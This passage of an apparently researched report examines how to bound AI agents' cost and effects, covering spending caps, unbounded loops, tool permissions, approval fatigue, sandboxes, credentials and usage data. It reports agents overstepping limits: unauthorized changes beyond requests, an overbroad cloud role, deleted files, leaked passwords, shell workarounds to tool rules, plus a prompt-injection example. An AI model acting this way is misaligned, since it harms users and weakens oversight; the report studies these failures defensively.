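2. The main agent's response costs $0.40, which brings the total to $5.39. The SDK now refuses to start any more subagents and stops the ones that are running.
3. The subagents finish the responses they have already begun, at $0.30 each. This adds $0.90, and the run ends at $6.29.

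The run in this example has gone 26% over its cap. Anthropic advises developers to leave headroom for such overruns. A developer who couldn't spend more than $5 would have to set the cap at $3.70, since the last four responses can add $1.30.

More generally, suppose the cap is B dollars, no response can cost more than R, and k subagents are running when the total reaches the cap. If each subagent finishes at most one more response, the run costs no more than B + (k + 1)R. The largest possible call to Claude Fable 5.2 costs about $12, so a $5 cap with three subagents guarantees only that the run will cost less than about $53. The total would get near that only with four almost full context windows at once. A developer can reduce R by lowering the output limit and compacting the history earlier.

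The overshoot doesn't grow with the length of the run, so it matters much less for large budgets. The same four responses would take a $500 run 0.26% over its cap.

Other gaps are harder to measure. Versions of Claude Code before 2.1.217 lack the rules that block new subagents and stop those already running, so a run could exceed the cap by more. If a session crashes, the final result may report a cost of zero, and a developer who adds up these results to track daily spending would get too low a total. The cap counts only the cost of using the model, so if the agent rents a server, the rent doesn't count towards the $5.

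### Budgets that the model can exceed

By contrast, Anthropic's task budgets, mentioned earlier, are advisory. The developer sets a total for the whole run, such as 64,000 tokens. Anthropic's server then adds a marker to the conversation showing how many tokens remain, and updates it as the model generates text and reads tool results. The model can use this countdown to pace its work and finish with a summary instead of stopping partway through. It also reasons less as the budget runs down.

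The run doesn't stop automatically when the count reaches zero. Anthropic describes the budget as "a soft hint, not a hard cap" and says Claude may exceed it to finish an action if interrupting would be more disruptive. Suppose an agent is moving 30 customer records between databases and has two left when its budget runs out. With an advisory budget, it can move the last two and then stop, whereas a hard cap might leave the records split between the databases.

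The same flexibility makes the budget unsuitable as protection against a stuck run, since it depends on the model to stop. Anthropic recommends combining it with the output limit to get a hard cap on cost. But the output limit applies to each response, so the combination caps a run's cost only if the developer also limits the number of responses.

A developer probably can't combine a task budget with the SDK's dollar cap either, because the SDK runs on Claude Code, where task budgets do not work. To get both a countdown and a hard cap, she would have to write her own loop and count the turns or dollars in it.

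She would also have to keep the units separate. The task budget doesn't count the rereading she is billed for, so a budget that looks generous in one unit may be tight in the other.

A task budget can start over too. If the agent stops because its budget has run out and the user types "Continue.", that message starts a new budget, although the earlier history still counts against it while it remains in the conversation. The countdown can also reset by accident if the developer's own code replaces old messages with a summary. The server has no record of how much of the budget the agent used on those messages, so that code has to send the remaining amount with every later request. Otherwise the countdown restarts from the full budget, minus whatever is still in the conversation.

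The smallest budget Anthropic accepts is 20,000 tokens, more than the agent in its security-audit example used. To choose a figure, Anthropic suggests running a sample of tasks without a budget and starting from the 99th percentile of their token use. The developer can then test higher and lower values. Because the budget is advisory, tasks that exceed it aren't interrupted, as they would be under a hard cap.

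### A wallet that refills itself

The simplest hard limit on spending is a prepaid balance. When the money runs out, the provider rejects the next call, whichever framework made it and however many agents are running. Many customers don't want their work to stop, so they let the balance refill automatically.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* that Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, checked his usage on his phone at dinner and found that a weekend of coding with Claude had cost him $1,000. He had set his token wallet to charge his card another $1,000 whenever it was empty. Many of his employees have spending limits and need approval to exceed them, but he had none.

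A wallet like this doesn't limit spending, because each payment is fixed at $1,000 but the number of payments has no maximum. If Jenkins had allowed no more than three refills a month, he could have spent at most $4,000, including the initial balance. He found out about the spending because he happened to look. A message to his phone at every refill would have given him a chance to stop it, though it wouldn't have been a limit.

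The story is weaker evidence about runaway agents because Jenkins was taking part in the session from his phone, although he blames much of the waste on the agent's mistakes. He told Lichtenberg that he would find himself "just chatting", approving one suggestion after another until the project had gone in a direction he didn't want. A cap on the turns in each run might not have helped, because every approval could have started a new run.

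### Loops that no limit covers

A limit also fails if the agent repeats something that the limit doesn't count. To find such cases, Hou and colleagues built IAL-SCAN, a program that searches source code for what they call infinite agentic loops. In July 2026 they reported the results for 6,549 public projects, all written in Python with at least one of eight agent frameworks. The search has four stages:

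1. IAL-SCAN records every loop, model call, tool call and limit in the code. It includes connections that exist only through the framework, such as a tool that the developer registers in one file and the framework calls later.
2. It looks for paths that lead back to their own starting point. It keeps those that can make a costly call or lengthen the history on every pass.
3. It discards a path if a limit covers it.
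4. GPT-5.5 filters out likely false alarms, and the researchers check the rest by hand.

The first three stages left 340 candidates. GPT-5.5 reduced these to 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 unbounded loops in 47 projects, or 0.7% of all the projects. The other six loops did have a limit, but the program had not detected it, for example because it was a framework's default or was set elsewhere in the code.

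The third stage depends on whether a limit applies to the path that repeats, which is a stricter test than whether the code contains a limit. Suppose a writing agent may take ten turns per draft, and a second agent returns each draft for revision until it approves one. Every draft stays within the ten-turn limit, but the number of drafts has no maximum. If the developer also allows at most five drafts, the writing agent can take at most 50 turns in total.

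One confirmed case, in a project called Bisheng, has an exit but no limit. An outer loop continues for as long as the model requests tools, and an inner loop goes through the requests one by one. The code's "break" command ends only the inner loop, and the outer loop then sends the lengthened history to the model again.

The rule also helps explain how a LangGraph agent can keep running despite the default limit. LangGraph counts super-steps, and a loop inside a single node uses only one, however often it repeats. The NVIDIA assistant that kept prompting its model for "a real output" appears to have had such a loop.

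| What repeats | Confirmed loops | Projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The program retries after an error or a rejected answer | 17 | 10 |
| The model keeps requesting tools | 16 | 11 |
| Agents keep sending each other messages | 14 | 13 |
| A workflow returns to an earlier step | 9 | 8 |
| Messages feed back into the code that handles them | 7 | 2 |
| A runner, a delegated agent or an evaluator starts the work again | 5 | 4 |

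All 68 loops lacked an effective limit. Other causes overlapped. In 28 loops the result of a tool could trigger another attempt, in 26 the model's output determined when to stop, and 23 had no proper exit. Two thirds of the loops were in projects that used LangGraph or AutoGen, but the researchers did not report how many of the 6,549 projects used each framework, so this doesn't show that those frameworks are riskier.

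The true number of unbounded loops is probably higher than 68. Hou and colleagues also had Codex and a plain GPT-5.5 prompt search the 264 projects that contained candidates, and when they checked their alerts, they found seven loops that IAL-SCAN had missed. Codex, limited to three minutes per project, found 50 of the original 68. When the researchers ran IAL-SCAN twice more on the same projects, it found 64 and then 60 of the 68, because GPT-5.5 filtered the candidates differently each time.

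IAL-SCAN can detect only loops that are visible in the code. An agent that keeps rerunning a passing test may be running in an ordinary loop with a limit of 1,000 turns. When two companies' agents answer each other's emails, neither company's code contains the whole loop.

The count also doesn't show how often these loops run far too long in practice. If a program retries until the model returns a valid plan, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of failing, it needs 1.05 attempts on average and will almost never make more than four. But if a particular request always leads to an invalid plan, the same code never stops. IAL-SCAN can't distinguish the two cases, because they differ only in the model's behaviour and the requests it receives.

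### Why not just stop the run?

One objection is that an agent is as easy to bound as a single response, because anyone can stop a computer program. The operating system can end the process after an hour, or the provider can refuse more calls, whatever the model generates. A timer outside the agent's own code would also stop loops that its internal limits miss, including the 68 that Hou and colleagues confirmed.

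The objection is largely right about the cost of using the model. A developer can set a maximum for a run and enforce it, with a small allowance for responses in progress. But a limit tight enough to be useful will also stop some runs that should have continued.

If a company sets a hard cap at the 99th percentile of its past token use per run, and new tasks resemble the old ones, the cap will cut off about one run in a hundred. At 1,000 runs a day, that is about ten unfinished jobs, and they are among the most expensive because each has used its whole token allowance. A higher cap would interrupt fewer jobs but let a stuck run use more tokens before it stops.

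The company also has to estimate that percentile from a limited record. If it has data on 100 runs, there is about a 37% chance (0.99^100) that all of them fall below the true 99th percentile. In that case, even a cap equal to the longest recorded run would cut off more than one run in a hundred.

Stuck runs in the record cause the opposite problem, a cap that is too high. In the earlier example, 2% of runs got stuck and continued to 1,000 turns, so the 99th percentile is 1,000 turns and a cap at that level would not shorten any run. A cap of 100 turns would stop every stuck run and no normal ones, but the developer can see this only if she examines the long runs separately. Stuck runs are harder to identify in practice, because token use can vary so widely between attempts at the same task that a very long run may not be stuck.

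Some frameworks let the developer treat a cap as a pause. Anthropic's SDK returns a session ID that the developer can use to resume a stopped run. In LangGraph, a program that saves its state after every super-step can continue from the last saved point with a higher limit. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* describes another option: the agent's program tracks the remaining steps and returns what it has before they run out. If a cap only pauses runs, someone has to review each stopped run and decide whether to spend more money on it.

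The interrupted runs may also have left work half done. For example, if an agent is renaming a function that 30 files use and the cap stops it after 18, a program that worked before the run is now broken. The programmer could discard a truncated response and ask again, but here she has to finish the change or undo it.

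## Limits on what an agent can do and on its effects

A command of fewer than 50 tokens can delete a folder or rent five servers from a cloud provider. Fifty output tokens from Claude Fable 5.2 cost a fifth of a cent. At $2 an hour each, the five servers cost $240 a day, and they keep running after the agent's run has ended. After 30 days the rent comes to $7,200, while the run's records may still show a cost of a few cents.

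A token limit can't cap the rent on servers that an agent starts, because the rent depends on how long the servers exist, not on how much text the model generates. To limit the rent, the developer has to restrict the agent's actions or the account it uses, or make sure someone can reverse the result.

### Lists of allowed and denied tools

The simplest restriction is a list of tool names, though such lists don't always work as their names suggest. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, "allowed_tools" lists the tools that run without asking for approval. Anthropic says that tools missing from this list are still available, though calls to them may need approval. To block a tool, the developer must add it to a second list, "disallowed_tools". After a refusal, the model typically tries another approach, as it does after other tool errors.

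Lists work best when each tool does one narrow thing and the rules cover its arguments as well as its name. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) tested such rules against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read. In their example, an agent summarizes a user's email and posts the summary to her on Slack, a chat service. The rules let it send Slack messages only to her, and the software blocks any call that no rule allows. If an email contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the software blocks the call even if the agent tries to follow the instruction.

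On AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks, these rules cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent still completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did without them. A cruder defence, which removed whole tools that a task didn't seem to need, stopped fewer attacks and left the agent able to complete fewer tasks. A language model wrote the rules for each task and updated them during the run. When a person reviewed the rules and every later request to widen them, no attack succeeded.

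A shell tool lets an agent run commands, and its single argument can contain almost any program. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 77 of them, a rule on another tool didn't cover the shell. For example, an agent that isn't allowed to open a file with its file-reading tool can print the contents with the shell command "cat".

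Developers can filter the text of commands, but 52 of the reports involved filters that failed because they didn't check what a command would do. A filter against deletion has to recognise "rm", "unlink", "find" with the option "-delete", Python's "os.remove" and many other forms. A rule that approves "find" because it usually only lists files would also approve the version that deletes them. People publish reports like these when something has gone wrong, so the counts show how rules fail but don't measure how often they do.

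Many users approve far more than they probably intend. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands by June 2026. Five percent approved every shell command, and another 43% approved an interpreter such as Python, which allows almost as much because a Python program can delete files or start other commands.

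Labels on tools don't solve this either. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a supplier mark a tool as read-only or destructive. The mark is only advisory, so a developer who allows only "read-only" tools is relying on the supplier to have labelled them correctly.

### Permitted steps with unwanted results

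Even a well-enforced list of permitted capabilities doesn't control what an agent uses them for. In their survey of agent security, Shi and colleagues give the example of permission to read email, which an agent can use to summarize meeting notes or to extract password-reset links.

Two permissions that are harmless on their own can also be harmful together. Suppose an agent may read customer records and post replies on a public support forum. A customer asks on the forum why his order is late, and the agent looks up his record and pastes it into the reply, including his home address. Each call passes its own check. A rule could block all posts after the agent has read a customer record, but that would also block the correct reply, which needs the delivery date from the same record.

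The harm may also come after the run ends. An agent that is allowed to edit files can edit the script that makes a company's nightly backups. The edit changes one file, and the run ends normally. The backups fail that night, and the company might not find out until it needs one.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often agents do more than an ordinary request authorizes, using tools they are allowed to use. Eleven models each did 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, with at most 16 steps per run. The researchers listed the changes each request authorized, and a program compared the list with what the agent did. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the agent made at least one change that was not on the list. For instance, an agent asked to reply to a customer about an outage might also comment on a linked internal ticket.

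The rate was 38.8% on ambiguous requests, such as "Forward Alice's Q3 Plan email" when Alice has sent two with that subject. The models had instructions to ask in such cases, but they often picked one email. Among all runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized change, compared with 4.1% of those on the 156 clear tasks. The overall figure overstates the rate on clear tasks because the study counts the goal of an ambiguous request as met whatever the agent does.

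Unauthorized changes were about twice as common when items were linked, like the meetings in a recurring series, or when related items were spread across several tools. The rate also varied widely between models that were about equally good at the tasks. DeepSeek V3.2 met 87.6% of goals and GPT-5.4 met 88.1%, but DeepSeek made unauthorized changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

An extra comment on a ticket is a minor effect, and the study didn't measure harm. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases in which an agent completes a harmless task but also does damage, such as deleting unrelated files. A user who sees that the task is complete may not look for the damage.

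### Human approval

A person who approves each action can consider whether it fits the task, which a list cannot do. But she reads the requests less carefully as they accumulate.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test attention, the company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

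The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic was also arguing for an automated check that replaces most requests. The check blocked 89% of the same commands, many more than the testers did, though it would still have let 116 through.

People describe themselves as more careful than this. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that constant approval defeats the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

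*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that, of 16 agent users, only 3 read permission requests carefully and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. The paper proposes making that button approve less, for example access to one folder instead of every use of the tool. A user who clicks without thinking would then grant only a limited permission.

Reading a request carefully may not be enough, because it often shows only a command, such as "npm test", and not the command's effects. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces either, so a reviewer who reads only the code could miss them.

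Another approach is to let people set an agent's permissions in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people without software backgrounds. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. For the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

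| Who decides | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model, which refers some actions to the user | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Rules the user set in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The rules reduced the number of requests but blocked the fewest unrequested actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

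The experiment probably overstates the danger. It involved no real money or messages, and Yan counted phoning the airport to confirm the flight as an unrequested action. All 31 people in the third group who were asked about that call approved it, and many users would want it in real life.

### Isolated environments

An isolated environment, or sandbox, limits the files, network addresses and system functions that a program can use. The operating system enforces these limits on the operation itself, so an attempt to delete a read-only file fails however the command is written.

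An agent can still do damage inside a sandbox. Zhong and colleagues describe agents that deleted project files they were allowed to edit and leaked passwords the sandbox could access. Sandboxes also blocked legitimate work, including tests and builds, and repeated offers to rerun a command outside the sandbox led some users to turn the sandbox off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) adds that approving everything inside a sandbox works only if the sandbox is configured correctly.

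*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured the downsides of such restrictions. Twelve coding agents attempted 89 tasks three times at each of three levels of restriction. The first level gave the agent full administrator rights, and the second removed them. The third also limited the agent to about 205 internet domains and let it write only to a few folders.

Every agent did worse at the strictest level. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its cost rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 points, and its cost rose by 21%. Part of the loss was unavoidable because seven tasks required something the restrictions ruled out. The table covers the other 82 tasks.

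| Outcome | No restrictions | Strictest level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

The agents rarely gave up when they hit a restriction. The researchers ran one agent 100 times on each of two tasks, with and without the restrictions. The median cost was about three times as high with the restrictions on both tasks, while the success rate on one stayed at 84%. Almost all of the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a tool from source code because the agent couldn't install it the usual way.

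Restricting an agent's actions can therefore make its runs longer and more expensive. If a developer tightens permissions but keeps the old token limit, the limit will probably cut off more runs. The agents in this experiment discovered the restrictions only through error messages, so describing the restrictions at the start might avoid some of the extra length and expense.

Many of the workarounds were legitimate. If the usual source of a software package was blocked, an agent could often get the same package from an approved site, so blocking an address doesn't necessarily stop an agent from getting what is hosted there. Davidovich and colleagues measured the drawbacks of the restrictions but not how much harm they prevent.

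### Credentials and limits on outside accounts

Most useful agents need access beyond the sandbox, for example to a database or a cloud provider. The agent identifies itself to the outside service with a credential, such as a password or digital key, and the service checks what that credential permits. An agent with a read-only key to a database can't delete a table, however it words the command.

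The usual weakness is a credential that permits too much. Agents can cause this themselves, as when someone inside Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data and it chose a role with full control of the cloud account. The automated check stopped it. *Aletheia* (2026) describes finding excess permissions by removing one and rerunning the task to see whether it still succeeds. This works for tasks with good tests, but a permission that one task doesn't need may be essential for the next.

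A credential that permits good uses of a right also permits bad ones. An agent that runs tests on rented servers needs permission to start servers, and a key that lets it start one will usually let it start five. The developer needs a separate limit on the server account, since the agent's spending cap covers only the cost of the model.

If the account allows at most N servers at once, each at p dollars an hour, the rent can't exceed 24Np dollars a day. With two servers at $2 an hour, that is $96. Automatic deletion after eight hours limits each pair to $32, but the agent can then start another pair, so the daily maximum is still $96 unless the account also limits how many servers the agent can start in total. These limits hold only if the agent's credential doesn't allow it to raise them.

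A spending alert is weaker. The five servers from the opening example would trigger a $100 alert after ten hours. If the alert arrives on Friday evening and nobody reads it for 60 hours, the servers will have cost another $600. A hard cap on the whole account would stop them sooner, but it might also shut down the company's website if that runs on the same account. Giving the agent a separate account avoids this.

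### Backups and undo

Predicting an action matters less if someone can reverse it. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users recovered their files, 31% of cases were easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort and 40% involved permanent loss.

Many programmers rely on Git, a program that records versions of a project's files. Git covers only the files they tell it to track, which often leaves out passwords and large data files. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which the agent can delete. A backup on a machine the agent can't reach is safer, although it will lack any work done since the last copy.

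Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS, which holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It also saves the state after every command, so the agent can inspect what a command did and go back. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the agent took the change to be part of the task, but the user could still reject it.

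On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS matched the ordinary setup's 99% success rate with fewer requests for approval. This is much better than the losses Davidovich and colleagues found, but tasks with a 99% success rate leave little room to distinguish good agents from excellent ones.

For files, this restores the main advantage of a single response, because the user can check the complete result before it takes effect. It doesn't help once an agent has read a secret and sent it elsewhere, so YoloFS prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files. It also doesn't cover payments, messages or rented servers. An email program could hold the agent's message as a draft, but if the agent needs a reply for its next step, the run can't continue until someone sends the draft.

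### When stopping causes the damage

Suppose an agent rents the five servers on turn 12, runs tests on them and would shut them down on turn 21. A cap of 20 turns would save the cost of one response but leave the servers running at $240 a day. The servers could also be left running if a rule lets the agent start them but forbids it to delete anything, or if the agent needs approval for the shutdown and the request arrives after the user has gone home.

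The order of the steps also affects whether an agent can be stopped safely. An agent that replaces an old access key on 12 machines might cancel the old key first and then install the new one. If it stops after three machines, the other nine can't connect. If it installs the new key everywhere before cancelling the old one, it can stop at any point and all 12 can still connect.

A developer can prepare for an interruption by giving each server an expiry time when it starts, or by having ordinary code clean up after every run, however the run ended. Either way, the developer has to know what the agent might leave behind. That is simple when the agent leaves only servers that all carry the same label, but much harder when it has a shell and a broad credential.

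### Penalties for side effects

Before language-model agents were common, researchers tried to make an agent avoid side effects by changing its goal. Early proposals penalised irreversible or large changes. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes an influential version, attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues proposed in 2020. The designer chooses some extra goals, and Q_i(s, a) measures how well the agent could pursue goal i after taking action a in situation s. The penalty is the sum of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, a₀)| over all the extra goals, where a₀ is a baseline action such as doing nothing. The agent maximises its ordinary reward minus λ times the scaled penalty, so a larger λ makes it more cautious. Deleting a folder would add to the penalty by reducing the agent's ability to reach any extra goal that needs those files.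 Renting servers might also add to it by increasing the agent's abilities, because the penalty counts gains as well as losses.

The method requires calculating every Q_i and gives no rule for choosing λ and no guarantee about how often harm occurs. Overman and Bayati replace the Q values with any numerical scores, including scores from smaller language models, and adjust λ during use, raising it after a bad outcome and lowering it after a harmless one. This keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes near a chosen target. Because λ rises only after something has gone wrong, the approach is better suited to limiting frequent small harms than to preventing a single deletion that must never happen. *Small agents should know what their tools do* mentions another 2026 system, POLAR, which blocks actions that are hard to reverse.

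### Narrow agents

Some agents are almost as easy to bound as a single response. One example is an agent that answers questions about a folder of contracts. The developer gives it a copy of the folder and tools to list, search and read the files. It has no shell, credentials or network connection, and the developer's software destroys the environment after an hour. The agent therefore can't alter the originals, contact anyone or leave a program running. A misleading passage in a contract could still make its answer wrong, but a person reads the answer before acting on it.

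This arrangement meets the condition on which McCann's argument depends, that a program can have an effect only through requests that other software checks. However, "read-only" needs a strict definition, because even fetching a web page can disclose information. The address can include a customer's name, which the site's owner then receives.

The agent that fixes failing tests can work in a similar way. It edits a copy of the project in a sandbox, runs the tests there and returns a list of changes. If the test script empties a database, it empties only a copy. The programmer has to spend time setting up the sandbox and reading the changes before she applies them, but she keeps most of the benefit of the agent.

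This doesn't work when the outside effect is the purpose of the task. An agent that books travel has to spend money, and an agent that answers customers has to send messages. A developer can limit the booking agent to one booking of at most $400, but it may still book the wrong flight.

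## What usage data and incidents show about deployed agents

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments in which researchers chose the tasks and the limits. Evidence about everyday use comes mainly from the companies that sell agents, because they hold the records, and from people who have described runs that went wrong.

### Task size and parallel agents

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analyses how people used Codex up to June 2026. All six authors are OpenAI employees or contractors, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* points out that every figure comes from the company that sells the product. Automated classifiers sorted users' requests and estimated how long an experienced person would need for each one without AI. The researchers didn't read the messages themselves.

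In December 2025, 35.4% of people with personal accounts sent at least one request that would have taken a person an hour or more. By May 2026, 70.2% did. The share who sent at least one request of eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. These figures come from a 0.1% sample of personal accounts whose owners let OpenAI train on their data. They count people, so someone who sent one eight-hour request and 300 quick questions in May is among the 25.6%.

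The first request in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to need over an hour of human work. If a developer bases a single cap for every run on the average request, the cap will probably cut off first requests most often.

Many of the runs that Johnston and colleagues counted were hardly agentic. In one week in June, 60.3% of Codex runs and 21.9% of ChatGPT runs used at least one tool. The other 39.7% of Codex runs were probably single responses, which an output limit alone can bound.

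In the same week, about two thirds of Codex users on personal and business accounts never had two agents working at once, compared with only 10.7% of OpenAI's own staff. At some point that week, 28.6% of staff had five or more running at once. On 11 June, the median employee's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours, equivalent to about three agents working around the clock.

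OpenAI does not limit its employees' usage, so these figures describe agents with few restrictions on length or cost. The running times exclude any silence of more than 30 minutes, which usually means that an agent is waiting for its user. They would also exclude a two-hour wait for a test program to finish.

### Spending inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) valued its researchers' use of coding agents at the prices customers pay. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of tokens a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day by November.

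Emberson fitted a trend to this spending for the research group Epoch AI in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The records still come from OpenAI, and the dollar values are not what the company pays to run the models. If use doubles roughly every month, it grows about eightfold in three months. A cap set at twice normal spending in August would have started to interrupt ordinary work in September.

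OpenAI does not report that any of this spending was accidental. A $7,000 day is normal for a tenth of its researchers, but the same bill would alarm most small companies. A monitoring program therefore needs information about who is running the agent and for what purpose before it can treat a large bill as a sign of a stuck run.

### Running time and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, its coding agent, from late 2025 to early 2026. It measures how long the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

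The median run lasted about 45 seconds. In early January, the longest 0.1% of runs each lasted more than 45 minutes, at least 60 times as long as the median run. That cutoff had been less than 25 minutes in late September, while almost every percentile below the 99th barely changed over the same months. The cutoff fell slightly after early January.

Users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

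That is plausible, but watching an agent controls the length of its run better than it controls the effects. Someone who sees an agent repeating a test can stop it after losing a few cents, but someone who sees it send the wrong email is too late to stop the email.

The study also gives the closest thing to a measured rate of stuck runs, which this report earlier assumed to be 2%. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, and in 17% of them the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. If that share holds for both new and experienced users, people stopped between 0.9% (17% of 5%) and 1.5% (17% of 9%) of runs for this reason. Some of those runs were probably just slow and would have finished. But the estimate leaves out every stuck run that nobody was watching, and those runs most need a limit.

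On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. About a third of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and 12% were to ask for a password or other access. Each pause bounds the run until the user replies, though Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask at the wrong moment or about things that don't matter.

Anthropic took a separate sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers who build their own agents on its models. Claude classified 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% as having some human involvement, and 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on the most complex.

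The 0.8% rate is per tool call, not per run, and amounts to about 8,000 irreversible actions in this sample. If these were spread evenly, a run with 50 tool calls would have a 33% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.992^50). They are almost certainly spread unevenly, since an agent that answers customers may send an email in every run and one that edits code may never send any. Anthropic could not link calls into runs for these customers, so it could not work out the true share of runs with an irreversible action. It also could not tell which actions were simulated or whether a person reviewed them later.

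### What a 27-hour task means

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports much longer times. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives figures of up to 27 hours for publicly available models on a new and harder set of tasks, and reports that the figure doubles about every 3.6 months. METR runs these tests itself, so the data don't come from a company that sells agents.

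The 27 hours are not the length of a run. They are a time horizon, which measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it has calculated earlier ones:

1. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it uses an expert's estimate.
2. An agent attempts each task six times, with a limit on tokens and time.
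3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds the point where the chance is 50%.

Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A task that takes a person 27 hours might take an agent an afternoon, but the agent would fail about half the time.

The time horizons are less certain than their trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, treating the human task times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

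An agent's time horizon is also a poor predictor of whether it will complete a particular task. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and got mixed results on the rest. Rerunning the agent after a failure would help only with the mixed third, and the user doesn't know beforehand which kind of task she has.

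The figures are lower for real work. For the November edition of *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed researchers' tasks without human intervention. In October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

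Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do at work. He estimates that METR's trend, extrapolated to September 2026, gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times the figure for OpenAI's internal tasks and 177 times the figure for Google's. By his estimates, agents have an 80% success rate on tasks of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

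Some of the gap, though not all of it, comes from differences in what the figures count. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while a researcher's request may be vague or impossible. OpenAI's figure also excludes any task in which a person stepped in, and people sometimes step in for reasons other than the agent's failure. In Anthropic's data, 5% of interruptions happened because the user had changed the requirements. The 26.7-hour figure was extrapolated from another index of model ability rather than measured in a test.

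In OpenAI's records for the six months before September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks included at least one human intervention. The length of such a run depends partly on when someone is free to respond. A budget for an agent therefore can't assume that it will complete tasks as long as its benchmark horizon unattended.

### Runs that cost too much

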